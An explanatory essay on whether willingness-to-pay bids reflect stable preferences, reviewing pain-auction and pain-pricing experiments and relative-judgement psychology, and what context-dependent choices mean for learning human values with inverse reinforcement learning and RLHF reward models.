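# Whether Willingness to Pay Reflects Stable Preferences, and What That Means for Learning Values from Choices

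## Willingness to pay, utility functions and learning from choices

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get or avoid something. Economists and health policymakers have long used it to value things that aren't bought and sold. In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) write that the price of pain affects, among other things, what painkillers sell for, which treatments are worth their cost, and how much compensation an injured person should receive. People who use such figures generally assume that each person trades money against discomfort at a steady rate.

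Suppose a volunteer in a laboratory feels an electric shock and offers 30 pence to avoid more like it. A few minutes later, after a series of different shocks and with slightly more money, the volunteer feels the same shock again and offers 50 pence. These amounts are invented, but Vlaev and colleagues found shifts of this kind when they auctioned pain relief. Relief from that shock might be worth 30 pence to the volunteer, or 50, or some other amount that neither bid reflects accurately. There may also be no such amount. Which of these is true matters to economists and, more recently, to people who build AI systems that learn what people value from their choices.

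The experimenter could instead have asked how much the volunteer would want to be paid to sit through the shocks. That amount is the volunteer's willingness to accept, which is the least money a person would take to give something up or put up with something unpleasant.

Economists define both quantities using a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Willingness to pay is then the price at which paying to avoid the shock has the same utility as keeping the money and feeling it. Nobody can observe utility directly, so economists infer what people prefer from what they choose, a practice called revealed preference. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces its formal side to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 proposed a consistency condition for choices. Roughly, if you pick apples when you could have had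 pears, you should not pick pears on another day when you could have had the apples. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a well-behaved utility function fits a finite list of purchases exactly when the purchases pass a similar test, extended to chains of choices.

The volunteer seems to fail it. With a limit of 30 pence, the volunteer would turn down relief at 40 pence, and so prefers 40 pence to relief. With a limit of 50 pence, the volunteer would buy relief at 45 pence, and so prefers relief to 45 pence. No single ranking of relief against money allows both preferences.

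An economist can remove the contradiction by saying that the volunteer was buying two different goods, relief after one run of shocks and relief after another. But this move works for any set of choices, so an economist who makes it too freely ends up with a utility function that fits whatever people do and therefore can't predict what they will do.

### The random-price auction

Asking people to name their highest price invites bargaining. A buyer who expects to pay whatever figure comes out of his mouth will shade it downwards, and a respondent who pays nothing at all can say anything. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a remedy in 1964, and experimenters still use it widely. It works like this:

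1. You state the highest price you would pay.
2. The experimenter draws a price at random.
3. If the drawn price is below yours, you buy, and you pay the drawn price.
4. If it is above yours, you buy nothing and keep your money.

Your bid settles whether you buy. It has no influence on what you pay, and that removes the reason to shade it.

Suppose relief is worth exactly 30 pence to you, and the experimenter sets the price by rolling a die marked 5, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 55 pence. The table shows your gain or loss (the relief's value minus the price you paid) for a low bid, an honest bid and a high bid.

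| Price on the die | Bid 10p | Bid 30p | Bid 50p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5p | +25p | +25p | +25p |
| 15p | 0 | +15p | +15p |
| 25p | 0 | +5p | +5p |
| 35p | 0 | 0 | −5p |
| 45p | 0 | 0 | −15p |
| 55p | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average per roll | 4.2p | 7.5p | 4.2p |

If you underbid, you miss two purchases you would have been glad to make, at 15 and 25 pence, and if you overbid, you make two that you regret, at 35 and 45 pence. The honest bid does at least as well as either of the others on every roll of the die, so it is the best one whatever the odds or your attitude to risk.

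Goethe tried something similar in 1797. He left a sealed reserve price with his lawyer and invited a publisher to make an offer for a new poem. If the offer reached the reserve, the publisher would pay the reserve and no more. The lawyer leaked the reserve price, so Goethe never found out how much the publisher was willing to pay.

The procedure has two weaknesses that matter for interpreting the experiments. First, bidders have little reason to think hard, because small errors cost so little. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 60 pence, a bid that misses your true value by 5 pence loses you about a fifth of a penny on average. Second, the argument for honest bidding assumes that the buyer knows what relief is worth to him. Someone who is unsure has no exact figure to report, so the guarantee that honesty is the best strategy no longer applies. The auction removes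 the motive to misreport a value, but it can't show that the buyer held that value before he was asked.

### The income effect

Standard theory allows one of the volunteer's changed circumstances, having more money, to change the bid. Richer people will usually pay more for the same relief because a pound means less to them, which economists call the income effect. The question is how large this effect should be when the extra wealth is, say, 40 pence.

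A common textbook assumption makes the arithmetic easy. Let the utility of money be the logarithm of wealth, w, and let the shock subtract a fixed amount, d. The highest acceptable price, b, then solves

ln(w − b) = ln(w) − d, which gives b = w × (1 − e^(−d)).

If utility is logarithmic in wealth, the bid is a fixed fraction of wealth. Someone with £20,000 who bids 30 pence is offering 0.0015 per cent of their wealth. If that person receives another 40 pence, the bid should rise by 0.0015 per cent of 40 pence, or about six ten-thousandths of a penny. Other utility functions are possible, but the bid would have to be some 1,700 times as sensitive to wealth as the logarithm implies to move by even one penny. Even a student who counts only the £50 that must last the week should raise a 30 pence bid by only about a quarter of a penny.

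If the volunteer instead counts only the endowment, the money the experimenter has just handed over to spend or keep, then a bid of 30 pence out of 40 is three quarters of their wealth. If the endowment doubles to 80 pence, the same formula gives a bid of 60. A few extra coins are therefore enough for a sharp test. A bid that barely changes fits someone who counts their whole wealth. If the bid changes a lot, either the person is treating the coins as a separate budget or something other than the income effect is changing the bid.

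The same reasoning applies to willingness to accept. On these assumptions, the volunteer with £20,000 who would pay 30 pence to avoid the shock should accept 30 pence to endure it, to within a thousandth of a penny. A wide gap between the two amounts is hard to explain by wealth when the stakes are this small.

### Three meanings of "stable"

People who argue over whether preferences are stable often mean different things by "stable", so they can easily refute one claim and think they have refuted another.

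A valuation may be stable over time, meaning that a person asked today and again next month under the same conditions gives the same answer. Failing this test need not trouble an economist much, because tastes change, and a person who has now felt the shock knows something he could only guess at before.

A valuation may be unaffected by irrelevant context, such as which shocks came just before or what number happened to be on the last page, when the thing on offer and the person's real situation stay the same. But an earlier shock is relevant if it has left the skin numb, because it changes how the next one feels. Wealth is relevant too, though 40 pence of it hardly is. Much of the dispute over particular experiments is about whether some feature is relevant.

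A person may already have a valuation before anyone asks and recall it, much as they would recall their birthday. The rival idea is a constructed preference, which the person forms from whatever is salient when they hear the question.

Someone who prices every minor discomfort at the cost of a cup of coffee may give the same answer for years by working it out afresh each time, without needing a stored price for this particular shock. Another person might have a settled dislike of the shock but report it unreliably. The bids of 30 and 50 pence show that bids depend on context, but a steady preference may still underlie them, and more bids of the same kind may not reveal whether one does.

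### Learning values from choices

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from their choices, ratings or other behaviour. It is attractive because nobody has managed to write down what people want precisely enough for a machine to pursue. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay from the AI safety literature, describes the boldest version, in which the system learns an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about and then pursues it more capably than humans could. Copying people would at best match their performance, so the system has to separate what they were trying to achieve from the mistakes they made.

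Inverse reinforcement learning is one family of methods that infer a reward function from a person's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function is the numerical target that the system is trained to maximise, and the system searches for behaviour that scores well on it. Inferring the reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the person turns reward into action, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. For example, a commuter who walks the long way home may like the park or may not know the short cut, and an observer can't tell which from the walk alone.

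Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the version that made chatbots usable. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then fit a reward model to people's preferences between its answers, and finally train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of the preference data. Asked about the South African president, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers preferred the second. Rawat distinguishes RLHF from inverse reinforcement learning because RLHF aims to train a good system rather than explain observed behaviour, whereas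 Lambert regards the two as closely related. The similarity matters more here, because both methods infer a hidden reward from people's choices.

To get from picks to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each item has a reward, r, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

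When two answers have equal rewards, the chance that people choose A is 50 per cent. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73 per cent, and if it is higher by 3, about 95. In training, developers use the same formula to infer rewards from choices, so if people choose A 73 times in 100, the fitted rewards end up about 1 apart. Adding 100 to every reward changes none of the probabilities, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only differences in reward. They cannot show whether both answers were good or both were dreadful. The formula is the logit model, which economists have long fitted to consumers' choices.

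The model allows only one kind of inconsistency. A person may choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday, and the model treats this as random variation around a fixed difference in reward. Because each item has one fixed reward, the differences add up. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, A must beat C 88 per cent of the time. Rawat notes that this is a stricter requirement than the consistency tests of revealed preference.

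The volunteer might pick relief over 40 pence in 80 choices out of 100 after mild shocks, but in only 20 out of 100 after severe ones. Fitting the two sets of choices separately puts the utility of relief about 1.4 above that of the money after mild shocks and about 1.4 below it after severe ones. If the sets are pooled, relief wins 100 times in 200 and the fitted difference is zero. That would mean the volunteer was indifferent, which he never was during the experiment. More data of the same sort would make this estimate more precise without correcting it.

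A developer could let the reward depend on what came before. In RLHF it already depends on the question as well as the answer, but usually not on the other answers the rater has already read. Lambert traces the difficulty to the origins of reinforcement learning, which engineers designed for problems where the same action in the same state earns a fixed return, whereas human preferences drift with experience. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one reader raised a similar objection, arguing that a person with different life experiences would end up with different values, so no amount of testing could yield one complete and consistent utility function. The essay's author replied that anyone who believes this has good reason to think the search for a true human utility function is doomed, and suggested starting from the person as he is now, memories included, as one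 way around the problem. That still leaves open which moment counts as "now" for the volunteer, whose price moved from 30 pence to 50 within a few minutes.

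## The experiment that put a price on pain

Vlaev and colleagues auctioned relief from electric shocks because such relief has no market price for people to remember. A shopper who values a coffee at £3 may only be remembering what cafés charge, in which case her answer will look stable even if her preference isn't. With shocks, buyers can also feel a sample before they bid, and an experimenter can deliver the same shock repeatedly.

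The experimenters began by finding three strengths of shock that each volunteer rated 4, 6 and 8 for pain. These became that person's low, medium and high shocks, so a medium shock meant roughly the same reported discomfort for everybody, even if the electrical strength differed. Each volunteer then went through 60 trials, which ran like this:

1. The volunteer received an endowment of 40 or 80 pence.
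2. The volunteer felt one sample shock.
3. The volunteer stated the most they would pay to avoid 15 more shocks of the same strength.
4. A random-price auction settled whether the volunteer bought relief for that trial or kept the money and sat through all 15 shocks.

Each block of trials used only two of the three shock strengths, so medium shocks appeared with low ones in some blocks and with high ones in others. The person, the medium shock, the endowment and the auction rules were the same in both. Someone with a settled price for relief from a medium shock should have bid that price in both kinds of block.

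### What the volunteers bid

The volunteers paid more to avoid medium shocks when the other shocks in the block were low than when they were high. Psychologists call this effect contrast. A judgement shifts away from the neighbouring items, so a medium shock seems worse beside mild ones. The gap also grew as a block went on, with fitted slopes of 0.96 and 1.73 pence per trial. At a penny a trial, it would grow by 10 pence over ten trials, a quarter of the smaller endowment. This growth looks like gradual adjustment to recent shocks, since a mistake at the start of a block would more likely fade.

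Doubling the endowment from 40 to 80 pence roughly doubled the bids. An income effect this large is very hard to defend, because it fits only someone who treats each trial's coins as their whole wealth. Over 60 trials, the endowments add up to £24 for one volunteer and £48 for another, so the better-paid volunteer was up to £24 richer if every trial paid out. Even if the student with £50 to last the week counted all of that money, the logarithm would raise her bids by only about a third.

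The study was small, and its report is inconsistent about the sample size. The text gives 34 participants, but the degrees of freedom (figures reported with a statistical test that depend on how many people it covers) imply 36. Two people are unlikely to account for the results, but in a sample this small the paper should make clear whether they were left out of something. Vlaev and colleagues also mention replicating the endowment result within the same people, which would be better evidence than a comparison between groups, since one group may contain more generous bidders. They only summarize that replication, so readers can't judge from the paper how closely it matched the main experiment.

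### The habit model

Vlaev and colleagues borrowed an idea from economics, habit formation, to explain the contrast between blocks. People get used to what they have and judge the next thing by how much it differs from that. A salary of £40,000 pleases someone who used to earn £30,000 but disappoints someone who used to earn £60,000.

In its simplest form the model is

utility now = u(c(t) − c(t−1)),

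where c(t) is the person's comfort on this trial and c(t−1) is their comfort on the one before. The function u is concave, which means that it flattens out as the change gets better. Going from a loss of 2 to a gain of 3 matters more than going from a gain of 3 to a gain of 8, although both are steps of 5.

Some invented numbers show how this produces the result. Let comfort be 10 without pain and 7, 5 and 2 under low, medium and high pain, and let the utility of a change x in comfort be u(x) = −exp(−0.2x). Suppose someone who has just had a low-pain trial is offered relief from a medium shock. With relief, comfort rises from 7 to 10, and utility is u(3), or −0.55. Without relief, comfort falls from 7 to 5, and utility is u(−2), or −1.49. Relief is worth the difference, about 0.94.

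After a trial of high pain, relief would raise comfort from 2 to 10, giving a utility of u(8) = −0.20. Without relief, comfort would still rise from 2 to 5, giving u(3) = −0.55. Relief is now worth only the difference, 0.35. Medium pain is already an improvement for someone who has just been in high pain, so they will pay less to escape it.

The same sum works for any previous trial:

| Previous trial | Utility with relief | Utility without relief | Value of relief |
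|---|---|---|---|
| No pain | −1.00 | −2.72 | 1.72 |
| Low pain | −0.55 | −1.49 | 0.94 |
| Medium pain | −0.37 | −1.00 | 0.63 |
| High pain | −0.20 | −0.55 | 0.35 |

In the model, earlier pain changes the value of relief only because u is curved. If u were a straight line, relief from medium pain would be worth 5 units whatever came before. With the numbers above, relief is worth 2.7 times as much after low pain as after high pain, but changing the 0.2 in the formula to 0.05 reduces that ratio to 1.3. The model therefore predicts which way the bids will move, but the size of the movement has to be fitted afterwards. Because the model applies one unchanging rule to each person's history, it is compatible with stable preferences.

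The one-trial version does not easily explain why the gap grows. If only the previous trial matters, the difference between the two kinds of block should reach its full size almost at once and then stay level. Suppose instead that the volunteer adjusts gradually, starting each block used to a comfort level of 5, and that each trial moves this reference level a fifth of the way towards the block's average, which is 6 with low and medium shocks and 3.5 with medium and high ones. The gap in the value of relief is then about 0.06 after one trial and 0.21 after five, and it levels off near 0.30. This is closer to what the volunteers did, but it requires fitting another number.

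The top row of the table raises a different difficulty. A volunteer who bought relief on the last trial felt only one sample shock. Taken literally, the model puts that person's comfort near 10, so relief from the next medium shock should be worth far more to them than to someone who has just had 15 shocks of any strength. Buying relief once would then make people willing to pay more for it the next time. Sorting the bids by whether the volunteer had just won the auction could test this. It would be a harder test of the model than the difference between blocks, because the model was introduced to explain that difference.

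The model can't explain why bids doubled when the endowment doubled, because its formula doesn't include money handed out at the start of a trial. Vlaev and colleagues attribute that result to narrow framing, the tendency to consider a decision in isolation from one's wider wealth and other decisions. The paper therefore explains its two findings separately, the shock result by a habit and the money result by narrow framing.

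### Did the scale do the doubling?

When the endowment doubled from 40 to 80 pence, the bidding scale and the range of random prices doubled too. This makes the endowment result much harder to interpret, because two different explanations predict the same bids. Someone who has no idea what relief is worth, but feels that a bid about halfway up the scale is right for this shock, will offer 20 pence with the small endowment and 40 with the large one. Someone with logarithmic utility who considers the endowment separately from their other money will also bid a constant fraction of it.

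The cap on bids adds to the problem because it can make a volunteer's valuation appear to change when it hasn't. A volunteer willing to pay 70 pence for relief could bid only 40 from the smaller endowment but the full 70 from the larger one. The cap can't explain an increase from 15 pence to 30, however, because both bids are well below the limit.

A buyer who knew what relief was worth to her would ignore the range of prices, but one who was unsure might take it as a hint about what people usually pay. In that case the doubling is evidence that she had no firm price of her own, but it is weak evidence about how she treats wealth. An experimenter could test this by changing the endowment and the price range separately, for example by giving some people 80 pence and others 40, and drawing prices between 0 and 40 pence for both groups. If the people with 80 pence still bid twice as much, narrow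 framing would look like a much better explanation than the price range.

The contrast between blocks is more reliable, because the scale did not change from one block to the next. The way people use a scale could still have contributed. A volunteer who likes to spread her answers out will put medium shocks near the top of the scale in a block where the alternative is low, and near the bottom where the alternative is high. But her answers affect what she pays. If she bids 30 pence for relief in one block and 15 in another just to spread out her answers, she will sometimes pay 25 pence for relief she wouldn't buy at 20 a few minutes later.

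Experimenters can also price pain without a bidding scale. In *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, Slimani and colleagues offered 90 people money to take electric shocks, and participants accepted or declined each offer. The shocks ranged from barely painful to the most each person would tolerate. One group saw offers spread evenly from nothing to $5, another saw offers from nothing to $10, and a third saw offers up to $5 that were spread exponentially. The price of a shock was the amount at which a participant was equally likely to accept or decline.

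That price depended on the average and the spread of the offers, and people wanted more money for the same pain when the offers ranged higher. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* compared this with the earlier finding by Vlaev and colleagues. Participants didn't mark a line or write down a number, so habits of filling in a scale can't fully explain the effect. But the offers differed, and participants may have had a sensible reason to respond to them. The same reviewer, discussing another result, wondered whether participants might feel that they could take only so much pain in one sitting. If they did, a person who had seen $10 offers would be right to turn down $3 and save her tolerance for a better offer.

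Other reviewers asked how many people were in each group and which statistical tests were used for some of the comparisons. They were also unsure about Slimani and colleagues' main claim, that the price of pain rises more and more steeply as the pain gets worse. A curve fitted the choices only slightly better than a straight line in two of the three groups, and no better in the third. These doubts don't overturn the effect of the offers, but they are a reason not to rely on its exact size.

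### Other people's bids

Vlaev and others returned to the auction in *Prices Need No Preferences* (2012), this time showing volunteers what other bidders were apparently offering. The shocks, one to the arm and one to the leg, were set to be equally painful. It was a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. This format rewards honest bids for the same reason the random-price auction does.

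The experimenters controlled the other bids, and for one of the two pains they made those bids rise or fall during the auction. The volunteers' bids moved towards the other bids, so two equally painful shocks could end up with different prices. When asked afterwards which pain they would rather put up with for longer, the volunteers still had no clear preference.

Other people's bids can be useful information when you buy a second-hand car, since another bidder may have noticed the rust. But volunteers who had just felt a shock could learn nothing from other people's bids about how it felt. At most they could learn what was normal to pay, and they seem to have treated that as a guide to what they should pay. This effect is closely related to the way people's prices can shift towards an arbitrary number.

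If the auction had changed how much the volunteers minded one of the shocks, their direct choices between the pains at the end should have shown it, but apparently they didn't. This fits the idea that people can rank two pains fairly steadily without having a settled rate for converting either into money. The test might have missed a small change in preference, and a finding of no difference is weaker evidence than a clear difference. Still, the result is awkward for anyone who infers people's preferences directly from their bids.

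### Does medium pain feel worse after low pain?

Bids may have differed between blocks because the pain itself differed. A run of high shocks may numb the skin, so that a medium shock afterwards hurts less and a lower bid for relief is reasonable. Bids alone can't rule this out, because people could make the same bid whether the pain changed or the price they put on it did.

Neuroscientists, including some from the original team, tried to separate the two by running the auction with volunteers in a brain scanner. The shocks went to the foot, and medium shocks again came in blocks with either low or high ones. The researchers looked first at the brain regions that usually become active during pain, which many neuroscientists call the pain matrix. If the surrounding shocks change the sensation, a medium shock should produce different activity there depending on the block.

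They found no sign that it did. Activity in those regions followed the actual strength of the shock. In part of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes that many studies link to valuation, activity followed the shock's rank within its block. Activity there differed depending on whether a medium shock was the worse or the milder of the two in its block. The researchers concluded that the brain registers pain in absolute terms and also ranks it against other pain felt around the same time, and that both influence what a person will pay.

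This makes the innocent explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because scanners measure blood flow, which might not reveal a modest change in how much a shock hurts. Blocks with only two kinds of shock also can't show that rank is what matters. The worse shock in a pair is always above the pair's average, so a brain area that responded to distance from the average would look much the same. Blocks with three or four unevenly spaced shock strengths would be a better test. The scans do support a distinction between feeling pain and pricing it, with context mostly affecting the pricing.

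### Money against rating scales

Garagnani, Schweinhardt and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the opposite. In *Improving Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*, they argue that money is a good measure of pain, and a much better one than asking people to rate it from 0 to 10. They ran three experiments with 330 healthy people in all, and preregistered them by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance.

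Each person felt one painful stimulus on the forearm. In one experiment it was an electric shock, at either 5 or 10 volts. In another it was five seconds of heat, at either 48 or 50 °C. In the last, everyone got the 50 °C heat after half an hour with a cream on the skin, which was an anaesthetic for half of them and a dummy for the other half. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which cream was which.

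Participants then rated the pain on three standard scales and made a series of choices between taking 10 Swiss francs with no further pain and taking a larger sum but feeling the same pain again. Someone who refused 17.50 francs with pain but accepted 20 had a price of 10 francs, the 20 minus the 10 they could have had without pain. This price is a willingness to accept, whereas Vlaev and colleagues measured willingness to pay. The computer picked one of the choices at random and carried it out, so a careless answer could lose participants money or cause them pain.

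People wanted an average of 5.59 francs for the weak shock and 16.43 for the strong one, and 4.53 for the lower temperature and 18.11 for the higher one. They wanted 5.19 francs with the anaesthetic cream and 20.66 with the dummy cream. The table gives the effect sizes that Garagnani and colleagues report, which measure the difference between two groups relative to the variation within them. Values above 1.2 count as very large, and a minus sign means the group with the milder treatment reported more pain.

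| Measure | Electric shock | Heat | Anaesthetic cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, choices listed in order | 1.72 | 1.71 | 1.84 |
| Money, choices shuffled | 1.15 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | −0.49 |
| Mark on a plain line | 0.48 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| Mark on a line with verbal labels | 0.18 | 0.45 | −0.52 |

The rating scales did worst with the anaesthetic cream. People given the real cream rated the heat as more painful than people given the dummy did, but their choices about money showed no such reversal. Nearly 96 per cent of those given the real cream believed they had the dummy. Garagnani and colleagues suggest that these participants expected a real anaesthetic to remove all the pain, decided they had the dummy when the heat still hurt, and may have exaggerated their ratings as a result.

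The results look very strong, but the money questions always came last, after each person had already rated the pain three times, and this order may have contributed to them. Prices and ratings were also only loosely related. Across the participants in each experiment, the correlation between the price from the ordered list and the 0 to 10 rating was 0.18 for shocks, 0.32 for heat and −0.15 for the creams, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The two may not measure the same thing. Garagnani and colleagues say their method measures how much people want to avoid pain, which may differ from how intense the pain feels.

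The same people made the money choices twice, once as an ordered list and once shuffled, and the two prices agreed much better, with correlations of 0.60, 0.83 and 0.91. A person's price was therefore somewhat stable across the two formats, at least over a few minutes and with the same sums on offer both times.

### Whether the findings conflict

In *How much does it hurt?*, Lancaster University's press release for the pricing study, co-author Carlos Alós-Ferrer says the problem with ratings is that one person's three might be another's five, and "those numbers can shift with experience." Vlaev and colleagues had found that prices also shift with experience, within a single session. Both findings can be true because the experiments varied different things.

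Vlaev and colleagues changed the context around the same medium shock, whereas Garagnani and colleagues changed the pain and kept the context the same. Each of Garagnani's participants felt one stimulus, had the same 10 francs to fall back on and chose from the same list of sums. If a longer list had doubled everybody's price, it would also have doubled the gap between the groups and the variation within them, leaving the effect sizes unchanged. The pricing study could therefore have produced every number in its table even if prices depended heavily on context.

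It is like an exam graded on a curve, where the marks can separate strong candidates from weak ones very well within one year and still be useless for comparing candidates from different years.

The pricing study is evidence against the most extreme reading of the 2009 result, that people have no sense of a pain's size and can only compare it with the pains around it. Each participant felt only the weak shock or only the strong one. If people could only compare, the two groups should have named similar prices, because the experiment gave them nothing else to compare the shock with. In fact, one group asked for about three times as much as the other. A defender of pure comparison might reply that participants were comparing the shock with pains they remembered from years before, such as burns or trips to the dentist. But those memories change slowly, so judgements based on them would be much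 steadier than judgements based on the last few shocks.

The income effect is a problem for money as a common measure because, under the logarithmic assumption, a person with twice the wealth should ask for twice as much to feel the same pain. Garagnani and colleagues saw no sign of this. Prices were almost unrelated to income in the heat and cream experiments, and people with higher incomes asked for slightly less in the shock experiment. Many participants were students who reported little or no income, but a student's income is a poor guide to what they can spend, and the team say the question needs studying in other groups. Still, we would expect this pattern if people treated laboratory money as a small separate budget, as Vlaev and colleagues thought their bidders did.

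Alós-Ferrer also accepts, in the Lancaster press release, that "different people still will put a different price on the same pain". This hardly matters in a drug trial, because the researchers need only the difference between the two groups. They assign people to the two treatments at random and ask everyone the same questions in the same setting, so differences in wealth and temperament should roughly even out. A court compensating an injured person needs the amount itself, so it would have to decide whether to ask the claimant after a good week or a bad one, and how large a sum to mention first.

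## The view that people judge by comparison and store no fixed values

Some psychologists think people can judge how one thing compares with another but have no inner scale on which each thing keeps its own value. On this view, the price someone will pay depends on what they can compare the item with at the time. Nick Chater, who co-wrote the pain auction study, developed this view with Neil Stewart and Gordon Brown at the University of Warwick. They begin with sensations such as pitch and length, because an experimenter can measure a tone exactly and so can tell whether someone has judged it correctly.

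### Naming tones and lengths

In a task psychologists call absolute identification, an experimenter plays you ten tones from low to high and numbers them 1 to 10. She then plays them one at a time in random order. After each one, you say its number and she tells you the right answer. You could tell any tone from its neighbour if you heard the two together, but people are surprisingly bad at identifying the tones one at a time, as George Miller pointed out in his 1956 paper on the number seven.

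Psychologists measure performance in bits. One bit is enough to name two equally likely items without error, two bits are enough for four, and three bits for eight. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) collects the limits that earlier researchers found for different senses. The last column of the table converts some of those limits into a number of items.

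| What varies | Limit in bits | Items a person could name without error |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch of a tone | 1.6–2.3 | 3–5 |
| Loudness of a tone | 1.9–2.2 | 4–5 |
| Saltiness or sweetness | 1.7 | 3 |
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 3 |
| Length of a line | 2.4–3.0 | 5–8 |
| Hue of a colour | 3.1–3.5 | 9–11 |
| Strength of an electric shock to the skin | 1.7 | 3 |

Vlaev and colleagues used three strengths of shock, which is about as many as people can reliably identify. Their volunteers could probably tell a medium shock from a high one, but people who can identify only three strengths are unlikely to store an exact price for each of thirty.

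Spacing the items further apart helps people at first, but hardly helps once neighbouring items are easy to tell apart. Stewart and colleagues played students ten tones that ran from 200 to 1,490 hertz, almost three octaves, and the students scored 1.41 bits, enough for two or three tones. Another group had scored exactly the same with ten tones less than half as far apart. In other experiments, people could tell two middle items apart almost perfectly when the set contained only those two, but often confused them when the set was larger. Their senses hadn't changed, so the difficulty probably arises later, when people turn what they have heard or seen into an answer.

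The limit applies to items that differ in only one respect. *Absolute Identification with Simple and Complex Stimuli* reports that people can identify thousands of letters and words. A shopper can likewise recognise thousands of products. But to price them, she has to place them all on a single scale of value, which may be more like naming tones.

People's answers in the task lean towards the previous item, so a loud tone that follows a quiet one gets too low a number. Items from further back have a weaker influence in the opposite direction. When a tone repeats the last one, people almost always name it correctly, and students in one of the ten-tone experiments did so for more than 98 per cent of repeats. Stewart, Brown and Chater found in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli* (2002) that earlier items have a strong influence even when people only have to sort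 sounds into two categories.

Stewart and Chater asked people to name eight loudnesses, each of which could come as a pure tone or as a hiss. When a tone followed a hiss or a hiss followed a tone, the earlier sound had less influence on people's answers, but they made more mistakes. If that influence were a bias on top of a basically absolute judgement, weakening it should have made them more accurate. They seem to have needed the earlier sound as a reference, and to have had trouble using it when the two sounds were of different kinds.

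### The relative judgement model

Stewart, Brown and Chater's relative judgement model explains these results without any long-term memory of how high or loud the items were. To name an item, a person starts from the last correct answer and adds the jump they have just perceived:

answer = last correct answer + perceived jump + noise.

If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds three steps higher, the answer is 7. The person needs to remember only one tone, and only until the next one arrives.

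The model's other main assumption is that earlier jumps affect how people perceive the latest one. Suppose the tones are 9, then 3, then 5. The latest jump is up by 2 and the one before it was down by 6. If a tenth of the earlier jump gets added to the latest one, the person perceives a rise of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 and answers about 4.4 instead of 5. This error is towards the previous tone, 3, and away from the tone before that, 9, so the same assumption produces both patterns in people's errors. When Stewart and colleagues fitted the model to their data, they found that the fraction was about a tenth.

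The model assumes that the noise in the formula grows with the number of answers still possible. After tone 4, a higher tone could be anything from 5 to 10, but after tone 8 it can only be 9 or 10. Tones at the ends of the range leave fewer possibilities on average, which helps to explain why people name them more accurately than those in the middle. Spreading the tones out makes no difference in the model, because the noise comes from choosing an answer and not from hearing the tone.

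In a direct test, Stewart and colleagues lied to 19 students after one tone in twenty, announcing an answer that was one too high or one too low. If people base each answer on the last one, the lie should shift their next answer, and it did, by 0.57 on average.

A student's next answer shifted even when he had made a real mistake and the false feedback told him he was right. This supports the relative judgement model over another explanation of the shift, which is that a student who hears he was wrong may decide he has been numbering all the tones wrongly and move his whole scale by one. A student who hears he was right has no reason to do that. However, the model had predicted a shift of 1, and the actual shift was 0.57. Stewart and colleagues suggest that students may also have been comparing each tone with the one before last.

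In 1984 Donald Laming had proposed an even simpler model, in which people can judge only whether an item is much less than, less than, equal to, more than or much more than the last one. Five equally common judgements carry 2.3 bits, which happens to match the highest of the limits for pitch. But the model doesn't explain why answers lean towards the previous item, and Laming accepted that it needed another principle to do so.

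### Evidence that people remember magnitudes

A few people have absolute pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, and ordinary listeners have some of this ability. In 1994 the psychologist Daniel Levitin asked 46 people to sing two pop songs from memory, and 40 per cent of them hit the recorded pitch on at least one. Random guessing among the twelve notes would give about 16 per cent. This shows that people can store a magnitude for a long time, but not that they can remember a tone they first heard ten minutes ago, since the singers had presumably heard those songs many times.

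Stewart and colleagues report some evidence against their own view. In earlier experiments, researchers had made a whole set of sounds louder or softer from one day to the next, and people's answers leaned towards the numbering they had used the day before. People who remembered only the last sound wouldn't have shown this bias. Stewart and colleagues concede that it may be too strong to say that long-term memories of magnitude are unavailable. They claim instead that these memories are poor, or that people don't use them for this task. The concession matters a lot for anyone extending the argument to values, because a vague memory of how bad a shock was might still support a vague but lasting price.

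Practice also raises the supposed limit. In *Revising the limits of learning in Absolute Identification* (2009), Dodds, Donkin and colleagues trained 12 people to name 30 line lengths over ten sessions. Accuracy rose by about a fifth, and the information in people's answers rose by about 0.8 bits, with no sign of levelling off. People might have been using the edge of the screen as a ruler, so the researchers repeated the experiment in a dark room with pairs of dots. People learned more slowly but still improved. In later work, one volunteer reached the equivalent of 17 or 18 lengths out of 36 after about ten hours of practice. Tones are harder to learn. Robert Nosofsky, who studies the task, practised for days in a soundproof booth and barely improved.

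Scott Brown, Tony Marley and Yves Lacouture published the first direct challenge to the model, *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007). They had found that people are especially accurate after a very large jump, such as from the shortest line to the longest. The relative judgement model predicts less precision there, because a jump up from the first line leaves nine possible answers. In his reply, *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (2007), Stewart confirmed the effect in three other sets of data. When he refitted the model to each person's answers one trial at a time, it predicted some of the improvement but not all. He got closer by assuming that people sometimes compare an item with the one before last.

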